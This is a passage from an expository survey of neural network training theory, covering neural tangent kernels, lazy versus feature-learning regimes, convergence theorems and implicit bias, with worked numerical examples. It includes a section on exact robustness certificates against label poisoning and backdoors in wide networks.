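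The output can still change a lot because there are so many weights. With 10,000 units, each uᵢ moves by about 0.01, which changes that unit's contribution to the output by about 0.0001. Gradient descent pushes all the contributions in the same direction, so together they change the output by about 1. If the weights moved equally far in random directions, most of the changes would cancel and the output would change by only about 0.01.

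Jacot and colleagues prove both facts for feed-forward networks of any depth. In the limit, the kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays constant for any fixed training time. In the proof, they take the layers' widths to infinity one after another and assume that the nonlinear function has a bounded second derivative. This assumption excludes the ReLU, though they suspect it is unnecessary. In one of their simulations with ReLU units, the kernel of a network of width 500 grew visibly over 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it hardly changed.

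Lee and colleagues let the widths of all the hidden layers grow together, and they also bound the error of the approximation. Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel on the training inputs, with λ_min positive. If the step size is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), then with probability close to 1 over the starting weights, the network and its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√n throughout training, where n is the width of the hidden layers. The bound holds for any input of length at most 1, including inputs outside the training data. "Order 1/√n" leaves out a constant factor, and the widths that proofs of this kind require for finite networks can be enormous.

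### Two examples, worked through

With a fixed kernel, the vector of training errors at time t is e^(−Kt) times the vector of initial errors, where K is the matrix of kernel values on all pairs of training inputs. The component of the initial errors along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−λt).

Suppose there are two training examples, the kernel matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the starting errors are (1, 0), so the network is already exactly right on the second example. The matrix has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3 and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1. Since (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1), the errors at time t are

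½e^(−3t)(1, 1) + ½e^(−t)(1, −1)

| Time t | Common part, ½e^(−3t) | Opposite part, ½e^(−t) | Errors on the two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.30 | (0.41, −0.19) |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | (0.21, −0.16) |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.07 | (0.07, −0.07) |

At first, training makes the error on the second example worse. The kernel value between the two examples is 1, so correcting the first output also lowers the second, whose error reaches about −0.19 before it recovers. Training reduces the average of the two errors faster than the difference between them. By t = 1 the average has almost vanished, and nearly all the remaining error is in the difference.

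With more examples, the order of learning still follows the eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest for 512 images of handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a pattern that is almost constant across the images, so an error shared by all of them shrinks about 42 times as fast as error in the second pattern. Patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, which Jacot and colleagues see as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits them.

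This is a precise guarantee about behaviour during training, but whether this order of learning is desirable depends on the data. A rare but important exception to a common pattern may lie mostly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The network would then learn it late, and might not learn it at all if training is stopped early.

### Which solution training reaches

The equation also determines the output on a new input x. Let k(x) be the list of kernel values between x and each training input, y the list of right answers, f₀(x) the starting output on x, and f₀ the list of starting outputs on the training inputs. If K has no zero eigenvalue, the output after unlimited training is

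f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀]

The first term is the prediction of kernel regression, a standard method that takes a weighted sum of the training answers, with weights that depend on how the kernel relates x to the training inputs. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function. It is zero on every training input but usually not elsewhere. In the one-point example, it is the whole output on (4, −3), because the kernel value between that input and the training input is 0.

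With this theory, we can answer all three questions from the one-point example. Training converges if every eigenvalue is positive and the step size is small enough, the eigenvalues determine how fast it converges, and the formula gives the solution it reaches. The starting outputs of a very wide network have a Gaussian distribution, so the final output on x does too. Lee and colleagues give the output's mean and variance throughout training, so one can compute the distribution of outputs on a new input without training any network. This distribution generally differs from the one Bayesian inference would give.

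### From feed-forward networks to almost any architecture

Proofs for feed-forward networks go through the layers one by one, which becomes difficult when an architecture reuses weights. A recurrent network, for example, applies the same matrix at every step of a sequence. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) replaces separate proofs for different architectures with one proof about a small programming language. A program in this language, called a tensor program, builds vectors of length n one at a time. Each instruction either multiplies an earlier vector by a weight matrix or its transpose, or applies a function entry by entry to earlier vectors. Tensor programs can compute both a network's output and its gradients.

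The central theorem about these programs is that when n is large, the entries of each vector behave like independent draws from a single distribution, which one can work out instruction by instruction. Averages over the entries therefore converge to fixed values as n grows. Yang writes the kernel as a sum of products of such averages and concludes that it has a fixed limit at initialisation. The result covers any combination of feed-forward layers, recurrent networks, convolutions, skip connections, pooling, normalisation and attention (which transformers use to combine information from different positions).

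The gradient calculation uses the transposes of the same matrices that produced the output, which complicates the analysis. Earlier theorists had treated a matrix and its transpose as independent. Yang proves that this gives the right kernel if the output layer's weights have mean zero, are independent of all the others, and appear nowhere else in the network. He also constructs a network that violates this condition because its output is a plain average of the last hidden layer. Assuming independence in this network gives a mean of 0 for a gradient whose true mean is 2.

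Yang's theorem concerns only the start of training. Yang and Littwin extend it by writing the whole run of SGD as one long tensor program. They prove that in the limit, a step on the example xₜ with step size 1 changes the output on any input x by

−K(x, xₜ) · L′(fₜ(xₜ))

where L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, and K is the limiting kernel from the start of training. They call a result architecturally universal if it holds for every reasonable architecture, and they take "reasonable" to mean that one can write the architecture as a tensor program. The conditions still rule out some ways of training:

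| | Covered by the fixed-kernel theorem | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameterisation | Random weights with the factor 1/√n in front of each hidden and output matrix, or any scheme that scales with width in the same way | Schemes with a smaller output factor, such as 1/n |
| Optimiser | SGD with any batch size and schedule of step sizes | Momentum and weight decay, for which a limit exists but the kernel generally changes from step to step |
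| Length of training | Any fixed number of steps, as the width goes to infinity | A number of steps that grows with the width |

Lee and colleagues note that a network with the ordinary parameterisation trains in the same way as one with the 1/√n scheme if its step sizes include a factor that depends on the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), a later paper in the series, develops separate infinite-width limits for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight individually.

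The third row of the table matters for guarantees about finished networks. Yang and Littwin fix the number of steps and then send the width to infinity, so their theorem does not establish how wide a network has to be, or whether the required width keeps growing as training continues. Lee and colleagues' bound holds at all times, but they prove it only for feed-forward networks.

Whether the theory covers transformers depends on which version of attention one means. To include attention, the programming language needs an instruction that averages the entries of a vector, which means dividing a sum by n. Ordinary transformers compute attention scores by dividing a sum of n products by √n. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) points out that an earlier Tensor Programs result about the outputs of attention layers relies on dividing by n, which makes the scores tend to zero,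 so attention gives every position the same weight. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) adds that scores divided by √n would stay random in the limit, which calls for a different kind of proof.

### The architecture survives in the kernel

The equation has the same form for every architecture, but the kernel depends on the architecture. In Yang's formula, the kernel is a sum over the weight matrices and the places where the network uses each one. Each term multiplies the similarity between the two inputs' representations at that place by the similarity between the error signals propagated back to it.

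Comparing a linear model with the ReLU network of Du and colleagues, in which only the first layer is trained, shows the difference. For two inputs of length 1, the linear model's kernel is the cosine of the angle between them. The ReLU network's kernel is that cosine times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs. At random starting weights, this fraction is (180° − angle)/360°. For an input x and its opposite −x, the linear kernel is −1, so training that raises the output on x lowers the output on −x just as fast. The ReLU kernel is 0 because no unit is active on both, so training on x doesn't change the output on −x.

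Both models follow the same law of training, but they generalise from x to −x differently. The law also doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. If an architecture first replaces each image by its average brightness, two images with the same average always have the same gradients. The kernel matrix then has a zero eigenvalue, and the network can never learn to give the two images different labels. To predict the result of training, one has to calculate the kernel for the particular architecture and data.

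### A guarantee against poisoned data

The kernel formula makes some questions about training much easier to answer, such as whether an attacker can change what the network does by altering some of the training data, which is called data poisoning. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change a given prediction. Without a formula for the result of training, checking this directly means retraining on every possible altered dataset. If an attacker can flip any five of 100 labels, there are about 75 million such datasets.

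In kernel regression with a starting output of zero, the prediction is the sum of aᵢyᵢ over the training labels yᵢ, and the weights aᵢ don't depend on the labels. The earlier kernel matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] gives weights of 0.6 and 0.3 for a new input whose kernel values with the two training examples are 1.5 and 1.2. With both labels +1, the prediction is 0.9. Flipping the second label reduces it to 0.3, which has the same sign, but flipping the first reduces it to −0.3. An attacker who can choose which label to flip can therefore change the predicted class, but one who can flip only the second label can't.

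With more examples, the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most. A positive prediction survives any r flips exactly when it is greater than twice the sum of its r largest contributions. We can check this by sorting the contributions instead of running training millions of times. If ten examples contributed 0.09 each, the prediction would again be 0.9, but it would survive any four flips.

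Gosch, Sabanayagam and co-authors developed certificates that use the kernel to describe how wide networks train. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers flipped labels and includes graph neural networks, which work on data with links between items. The task is semi-supervised node classification, in which some items in the graph have labels and the network infers the rest. An example is sorting scientific papers by subject using their citations. According to the paper, no one had certified graph networks against label poisoning before.

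The certificates are exact, meaning they find the true worst case for each prediction. An incomplete certificate can only underestimate robustness, so it may fail to certify a prediction that is in fact robust. With exact certificates, certified accuracy (the share of test items that the network classifies correctly under every allowed attack) measures the true worst case and allows a fair comparison between architectures.

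A companion paper, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), also covers backdoors, where the attacker wants a hidden trigger in an input to change the network's output. Altered training inputs are harder to certify against than flipped labels because they also change the kernel, so the proof has to cover every kernel the attacker could produce.

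These certificates are guarantees about a training procedure. They cover a set of possible datasets and apply to particular inputs outside the training data. They are exact for the kernel model but carry over to a real network only if it is wide enough. In the example with ten equal contributions, four flips leave a prediction of 0.18. The certificate protects a finite network only if the network's output stays within 0.18 of the kernel's prediction for every set of labels the attacker could choose. The theorem of Lee and colleagues guarantees this at some sufficiently large width, but gives no number for any particular network.

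### Lazy networks learn no features

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach argue that the near-linear behaviour comes from the scale of a model's output and is not specific to neural networks. They call training lazy when a model behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights. They show that essentially any model with adjustable weights trains this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant α.

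A model with one weight shows why. Let the output be α(a² − 1), where the weight a starts at 1, so the output starts at 0. Let the target be 1. Training ends when a² = 1 + 1/α. The slope of the output is 2αa, so the kernel is 4α²a², which grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training.

| Multiplier α | Final weight a | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | Elevenfold |
| 1 | 1.41 | Twofold |
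| 100 | 1.005 | 1% |

With a large multiplier, a tiny change in the weight is enough to fit the target, so the slope barely changes. The kernel therefore stays almost fixed, even though the model has a width of one.

Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the same contrast in a network. They train a student network with 200 hidden units to imitate a teacher network with three. When they multiply the student's output by 0.1, its weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. When they multiply it by 30, the loss still falls, but the weights hardly move. The first behaviour is an example of the feature-learning regime, in which the network's internal representations change substantially. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but Simon and colleagues report general agreement that it requires at least a change in the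 hidden units' responses to a given input, which does not occur in the NTK limit.

Infinite width alone doesn't make a network lazy. If the factor 1/√n in front of the one-hidden-layer network becomes 1/n, and the step size grows to match, each weight has to move by order 1 to change the output by order 1. The kernel then changes during training even at infinite width. Simon and colleagues take this as a reason to think that the NTK limit is the wrong infinite-width limit to study. Practitioners now use a related scaling for deep networks, the maximal update parameterisation.

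### What a fixed kernel costs in training data

A network in the lazy regime can need far more examples than the problem requires. Suppose the target is again a monomial on 100 bits, but of degree 3, so it is the product of three of the bits. There are 161,700 such products. Kernel regression on N examples, starting from an output of zero, produces a linear combination of the N functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_N). The labels determine only the coefficients, so all the possible predictors lie in a space of at most N dimensions.

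Any two different products are perpendicular, in the sense that they have zero correlation over all inputs. A space of N dimensions cannot be close to many perpendicular directions at once, because the squared lengths of their projections onto it add up to at most N. The mean squared error, averaged over all the possible targets, is therefore at least

1 − N/161,700

A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. With 10,000 examples the error is still at least 0.94, and reaching 0.5 takes at least 80,850. Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than 100 examples, so the obstacle is the fixed kernel. The bound holds for every kernel, so a different architecture can't help unless its designer already has some idea which bits matter.

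A network that learns features can escape this bound because its kernel changes in response to the labels. It won't necessarily do better, and some products are hard for ordinary gradient descent too. But Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on only a few directions in the input. The networks find those directions during training and concentrate on them.

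This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the kernel to make guarantees about ordinary networks. If a network has learned features, its predictions no longer depend on the training labels through the fixed weights aᵢ, so a poisoning certificate for the kernel could be wrong about that network. The limitation also follows from how the theory avoids the universality results, in which SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. In the NTK limit, SGD can carry out only kernel regression, and the proofs are exact because kernel regression is simple.

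### The kernel as a reference point

One can defend the theory without claiming that real networks are lazy. Simon and colleagues compare linearised networks to the harmonic oscillator, which physicists can solve completely and which resembles more complicated systems closely enough to teach something about them. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains the theory's appeal in terms of optimisation. The loss is a non-convex function of the weights, while the kernel description is a convex problem, which has no bad local minima. Theorists can then use the established tools for kernel regression to study how wide networks generalise.

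For linearised networks, theorists can predict the average error on new data for any target function, given the structure of the inputs. They can also trace the tendency to learn simple functions to the architecture and the data. Simon and colleagues add that linearised models reproduce double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as the model grows. These models also reproduce scaling laws, which describe how error declines regularly with more data or larger models. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model is also close to linear.

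I find this defence convincing for explanation and much less so for guarantees.

A simplified model can explain double descent without closely matching any actual network, but a certificate requires a bound on the difference between the model and the network.

Convergence theorems for finite networks can hold even if the kernel changes during training, as long as its smallest eigenvalue on the training inputs stays above some positive number. This lower bound ensures that the training error keeps shrinking at a guaranteed rate.

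## Convergence theorems: when training reaches a good solution

Gradient descent provably reaches a nearly flat point on almost any smooth loss, but a flat point can still have a high loss. Theorems that guarantee a low training loss need stronger assumptions, such as a very wide network or initial weights close to a solution. The theorems below that also guarantee correct answers on new inputs specify almost every detail of the task.

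### Smooth losses and nearly flat points

A loss is β-smooth if its curvature stays between −β and β in every direction. It then never rises above a parabola of curvature β that touches it at the current weights θ, so for any new weights θ′

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Gradient descent with step size 1/β moves to θ′ = θ − ∇L(θ)/β. The middle term becomes −‖∇L(θ)‖²/β and the last term becomes ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β), which leaves

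L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β)

Theorists call this the descent lemma. Every step lowers the loss, and steeper points give larger drops. If the loss starts at L₀ and can't go below L*, the drops over T steps add up to at most L₀ − L*. The smallest squared gradient along the way is no larger than the average, so

min‖∇L‖² ≤ 2β(L₀ − L*)/T

For example, suppose β = 50 and L₀ − L* = 2. After 20,000 steps, the bound on the squared gradient length is 2 × 50 × 2/20,000 = 0.01, so the gradient had length 0.1 or less at some point in the run. Guaranteeing a length of 0.01 or less takes two million steps.

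The derivation assumes nothing about the data, and nothing about the architecture except smoothness, which doesn't always hold. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, and losses that multiply weights together often have no single β that bounds the curvature everywhere. For instance, the loss (ab − 1)² from the first section has solutions with arbitrarily large curvature. The proof only needs β to bound the curvature along the path that training takes, but that bound is hard to know in advance, and practical step sizes are sometimes larger than it allows.

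The larger weakness is that the theorem's conclusion can hold even when the loss stays high. The loss (ab − 1)² can reach zero, but it also has a flat point at (0, 0), where the loss is 1. If training starts at (1, −1) with a step size of 1/8, the weights move to (0.5, −0.5), then to about (0.34, −0.34), and continue towards (0, 0). The loss goes from 4 to 1.56 to 1.25 and never gets below 1, yet this run satisfies the theorem. A random start almost never lies exactly on the line that leads to (0, 0), but training that starts near that line can stay close to the flat point for many steps before it escapes.

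### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

To guarantee a low loss, we need an assumption that rules out flat points with a high loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition does this with one inequality. For some μ > 0 and all weights θ,

L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2μ)

If the gradient is zero, the left side must be zero too, so every flat point is a global minimum. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) points out that there may be many global minima.

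Combining the condition with the descent lemma takes one line, and *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (2022) gives the proof in full. Each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), and the PL condition makes this at least (μ/β)(L − L*). The excess loss after k steps is therefore at most

(1 − μ/β)ᵏ(L₀ − L*)

With β = 50, μ = 1 and a starting excess of 2, the excess after 1,000 steps is below 4 × 10⁻⁹. Without the PL condition, we know only that the gradient's length was at most 0.45 at some point during those steps.

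The one-point example from the first section satisfies the condition. Its loss is ½e² and its squared gradient is 25e², so μ = 25. Its largest curvature β is also 25, so 1 − μ/β = 0. One step of size 1/25 should therefore reach a solution, as it did at η = 0.04.

Boris Polyak proposed the condition in 1963, but it became popular in machine learning much later. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, showed that it is weaker than the main alternatives explored over the previous 25 years. The three researchers recall in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026) that they had been looking for the simplest proof of a linear rate for least squares. The textbook assumption, strong convexity, requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, so it fails whenever there is a whole line of solutions.

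Convexity alone doesn't guarantee such a rate. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cites a proof by Yurii Nesterov that gradient descent approaches the optimal point arbitrarily slowly on some smooth convex functions. In *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*, Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022) prove that, for smooth losses and fixed step sizes, the PL condition is both necessary and sufficient for linear convergence to the optimal value. So a theorem that guarantees this rate for neural networks has to establish some form of the PL condition, at least in the region where training takes place.

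### Why very wide networks fit their training data

The neural tangent kernel can be used to establish the PL condition. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and e is the list of errors on the n training examples, the gradient is the sum of eⱼ∇f(xⱼ). Its squared length is eᵀKe, where K is the n-by-n kernel matrix. This is at least λ_min‖e‖², or 2λ_min times the loss, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The loss therefore satisfies the PL condition with μ = λ_min wherever λ_min is positive.

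In the example with the loss (ab − 1)², the model is the product ab, and K has the single entry a² + b². This entry is zero only at (0, 0), the only flat point with a high loss.

The theorems concern overparameterised networks, which have more weights than examples, because the rank of K can't exceed the number of weights. If there are fewer weights than examples, λ_min is zero and the argument fails.

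Du and colleagues prove their theorem about networks with one hidden layer by showing that λ_min never gets close to zero. The difficulty is that λ_min could fall during training, and the proof handles it like this:

1. At random starting weights, a wide enough network has a kernel close to its infinite-width limit, whose smallest eigenvalue is λ₀. So λ_min starts above λ₀/2 with high probability.
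2. As long as λ_min stays above λ₀/2, the errors shrink exponentially. The gradients shrink with them, which limits the total distance that each hidden unit's weights can travel. The limit is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the width.
3. The kernel changes only when hidden units switch on or off for some training input. If m is large enough, the weights travel so little that few units switch, and λ_min can't fall to λ₀/2. The condition in step 2 therefore never fails.

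Step 3 makes the theorem's required width grow like n⁶. For 1,000 examples, storing one four-byte number for each of 10¹⁸ hidden units would take four billion gigabytes, and the other factors in the requirement usually push the width higher. The rank condition requires far fewer hidden units. If the inputs are images with 784 pixels, two hidden units already have 1,568 first-layer weights, which is more than the number of examples. For this dataset, the width that the proof shows is sufficient is about 10¹⁸ times the width that the rank argument shows is necessary, and the width actually required for training lies somewhere between them.

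*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, extends the approach to networks with many layers. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples and the number of layers. Later theorists tried to reduce it towards the widths of networks that people actually train, as in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

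Even if the theorem of Du and colleagues required a smaller width, it wouldn't guarantee anything about new inputs, because it also covers random labels. The limiting kernel matrix depends only on the inputs, so replacing every label with the result of a coin toss leaves λ₀, the required width and the guaranteed rate unchanged.

### Mean-field networks, where the units move

In the proof of Du and colleagues, each unit's weights stay close to where they started. Mean-field theory describes wide networks whose units can move a long way. It uses the scaling with 1/n in front of the output, so that a network with one hidden layer computes the average

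f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢx)

The order of the units doesn't matter, so we can describe the network by the distribution of the pairs (uᵢ, vᵢ). As n grows, this distribution becomes continuous, and training becomes a flow that moves it through the space of possible units.

The output is linear in the distribution, so an equal mixture of two distributions gives the average of their outputs. A squared-error loss is therefore convex in the distribution, though not in the weights. This convexity isn't enough to guarantee convergence, because gradient descent moves each unit continuously and can't remove units in one place and create them in another. For instance, if all the units start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so even an infinitely wide network behaves as though it had a single unit.

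Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove that the flow reaches a global minimum with a suitable starting distribution. Their theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many units, so it doesn't give a sufficient width for a finite network. But it shows that convergence can be proved without keeping the network lazy, a requirement that was the main limitation of the kernel results.

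### Deep residual networks and transformers

Modern networks have many layers, and most use residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. When each of many layers makes a small change, the data change almost continuously as they pass through the network, and depth plays the role of time.

Three papers use this idea. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) studies residual networks without attention. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) studies transformers trained with AdamW, the optimiser used to train most large language models. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) studies the infinite model directly. In the table, ℓ is the depth, M the hidden width, D the number of values that represent each input between layers, H the number of attention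 heads per layer, and N the number of training examples.

| | Assumptions | Conclusion | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaintron and colleagues | Gradient descent that clips large values; smooth activation; D at most a constant times M; fixed number of steps | The network differs from its infinite limit by at most order 1/ℓ + √(D/(ℓM)) + 1/√D | A limit |
| Gibson and Reisinger | AdamW; attention layers only; no normalisation; every token can attend to every other; fixed number of steps | The network differs from its infinite limit by at most order 1/ℓ + 1/(ℓ^(1/3)H^(1/2)) | A limit |
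| Barboni and colleagues | Gradient flow; attention layers only; fixed key matrices; starting loss below Cλ₀³/N³ | The training loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cλ₀t/N) | A good solution |

A limit theorem establishes that large networks train alike, but not that they train well. For example, the theorem of Chaintron and colleagues allows step sizes of zero, in which case the network and its limit agree closely although neither learns anything.

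For the best choice of shape, the error bound of Chaintron and colleagues shrinks like P^(−1/6), where P is the number of weights, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many weights. They conjecture that the error in the final output shrinks like P^(−1/5), in which case halving it would take 32 times as many. Their experiments fit both rates well but used only ten training examples and 15 steps. The constant in the theorem grows super-exponentially with the number of steps and the number of examples, so the theorem gives no useful numerical guarantee for a long run. Chaintron and colleagues think the dependence on the number of examples could be improved.

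Gibson and Reisinger also fix the number of steps, but their bound holds for every input within a given distance of zero, including inputs outside the training data. The bound doesn't get worse as the number of tokens grows. These are strong conclusions for a transformer, but they require that every token can attend to every other. This excludes most text generators, in which a token can attend only to earlier ones.

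Part of their proof relies on a property of AdamW that has nothing to do with transformers. At each step with step size η, AdamW shrinks every weight by the factor 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay, and then adds an update of size at most ηU for some constant U. A weight whose size is at most U/λ ends the step with a size of at most

(1 − ηλ)U/λ + ηU = U/λ

so weights that start within this range never leave it, whatever the data and however long the run.

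Only Barboni and colleagues prove that training reaches a good solution. Like Du and colleagues, they show that the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel stays positive, but they ensure this by requiring a small starting loss L₀. If the PL condition holds with constant μ, gradient flow travels at most √(2L₀/μ). Here μ is proportional to λ₀/N, and the kernel is guaranteed to stay positive only within a distance proportional to λ₀/N of the start. Training must therefore finish within that distance, which requires L₀ to be below a constant times λ₀³/N³.

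This is a severe condition. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 reduces the permitted starting loss by a factor of a million even if λ₀ stays the same, and adding examples cannot raise λ₀. In one common initialisation that Barboni and colleagues analyse, the attention layers initially output zero, so the transformer returns each input token unchanged. With squared error, its starting loss is small only if every target is already close to its input.

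### Small transformers that provably learn an algorithm

Some theorists fix the task as well and prove what a network learns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) do this for depth-first search, a standard way to find a path through a directed graph. From the current point, or vertex, the search moves along an arrow to a vertex it hasn't visited yet. If there is none, it goes back to the vertex it came from and tries another branch.

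Their two-layer transformer predicts the next move. The first layer is fixed and copies information from the previous token. In the second layer, training adjusts only the matrices that determine attention. One head learns to propose unvisited neighbours, and the other learns to propose going back. All the training examples come from one graph shape with its N vertices relabelled in every possible way. Because the data and the chosen starting weights are both symmetric, gradient flow on four N-by-N matrices reduces to equations for eight numbers.

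Ma and Sojoudi prove that two quantities controlling the forward moves grow like 2 log t over training time t, and two controlling the backward moves grow like log t. A transformer's odds of choosing one move over another depend exponentially on the difference between their scores. Here that difference grows like log t, so the odds of choosing an unvisited neighbour over going back grow in proportion to t.

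| | Forward | Forward | Backward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted slope against log t | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted slope, equations for eight numbers | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fitted slope, training of the full matrices | 1.97 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The middle row checks the analysis of the reduced equations, and the last row is better evidence about training. The full matrices didn't stay symmetric, because each step used a random sample of 128 relabellings. They moved well away from the symmetric form early in training and then returned to it. The theorem doesn't cover this behaviour.

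The theorem also covers new inputs. For every graph with N vertices and every valid partial search, the loss from choosing a wrong move is at most a constant times t^(−(N−1)/N). Ma and Sojoudi tested this on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs with 16 vertices. The model got most kinds of state right by t ≈ 40, but took until t ≈ 20,000 for vertices with an arrow back to the vertex the search had come from. They also provide Lean proofs of their theoretical results, which a computer can check step by step.

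The result is sensitive to the starting weights. If all the entries of the trained matrices start equal, the backward head may never become active. Ma and Sojoudi avoid this by starting some entries slightly smaller than others.

The order of the updates can matter as much. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, train a transformer with one attention head to detect whether a particular symbol occurs in a word of any length. They prove that it learns the task if they update the output layer once, then the attention weights once, and then train the output layer until it converges. If they update the attention weights first, starting from uniform attention and with the same architecture and data, the error stays above a fixed constant for at least one choice of symbol, however long they then train the output layer. Training only one of the layers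 also fails.

In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer transformer that learns to imitate a "teacher", which averages the inputs at certain positions and applies a matrix to the result. The possible teachers include simple convolutional and graph networks. They prove that the excess error after T training steps is proportional to 1/T, with matching upper and lower bounds, so doubling the length of training halves the excess error and no better rate is possible. The transformer also does well on some kinds of data that differ from its training data. Zhang and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, an unlimited supply of examples, and attention that depends only on position.

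### Generality against strength

A theorem's conclusion has to be true in every case it covers. The descent lemma covers the run that ends at (0, 0) with a loss of 1, so it can't guarantee a low loss. The theorem of Du and colleagues covers labels chosen by coin toss, so it can't guarantee right answers on new inputs. Better mathematics won't remove either limit. Ma and Sojoudi can make a claim about every graph with N vertices because they exclude every other task and most architectures and starting weights.

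Other weaknesses in these results may come from the method of proof. Gibson and Reisinger cite an earlier error bound for residual networks of order 1/ℓ + 1/√(ℓH), which covers a finite set of inputs. Their own bound covers all inputs in a region but has a larger second term, which with 64 layers and 64 heads is 1/32 instead of 1/64, ignoring constants. They hope to close this gap in future work. The width of n⁶ and the super-exponential constants may also be far larger than necessary.

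One way to relax the trade-off is to measure a condition during training instead of assuming it beforehand. Barboni and colleagues prove a second version of their theorem that does not require a small starting loss. It assumes that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, stays above some positive number throughout training and that the weights stay bounded. They note that one could check the eigenvalue numerically during training. The inequality between the gradient and λ_min holds for any differentiable architecture with squared error, so the same check could apply to networks that no existing theorem covers.

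For 1,000 examples and a single output, the kernel matrix has a million entries, and a computer can find its smallest eigenvalue in seconds. For a trillion examples, it would have 10²⁴ entries, which is too many to compute. Even when the check is feasible, it supports a conclusion only about the training loss, which anyone can observe directly once the run has finished.

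## Implicit-bias theorems: which solution training picks

A convergence theorem does not establish which of the many low-loss solutions training picks. Proving which one it picks would let us predict how the trained network labels inputs outside the training data. For linear classifiers, theorists have proved that gradient descent picks the boundary as far as possible from the training examples. For other models, the solution depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights. In some cases, training provably picks a solution that is easy to fool.

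### The maximum-margin classifier

Suppose each training example xₙ has a label yₙ of +1 or −1, and for some weight vector w the sign of w·xₙ gives every label correctly. Soudry and colleagues study gradient descent on such data with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), and with other decreasing losses that have the same exponential tail. If w labels every example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss but never to zero, so the weights grow without bound during training. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of w, and usually a range of directions separates the two classes.

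The margin is the distance from the boundary w·x = 0 to the nearest training example. Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector for which yₙŵ·xₙ is at least 1 on every example. The remainder ρ(t), which includes the effect of the starting weights, stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually dominates.

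With the exponential loss e^(−y w·x), the proof rests on this idea:

1. Each example enters the gradient with the factor e^(−yₙw·xₙ). If yₙw·xₙ is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first factor is about 22,000 times the second, and the ratio keeps growing with the weights.
2. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, affect the gradient. The direction of w therefore becomes a combination of support vectors with coefficients that are never negative.
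3. A vector of this form satisfies the optimality conditions for the maximum-margin problem. That problem is convex, so any vector that satisfies the conditions is the solution.

The logarithm arises because, if yₙw·xₙ equals log t on the support vectors, the gradient is proportional to e^(−log t) = 1/t, which is the rate at which log t grows. The full proof also has to show that the direction converges.

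Convergence is very slow. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. For example, suppose the only training example is (2, 1), with label +1, and gradient flow on the exponential loss starts from (−1, 2), where the output on the example is 0. Solving the equation gives

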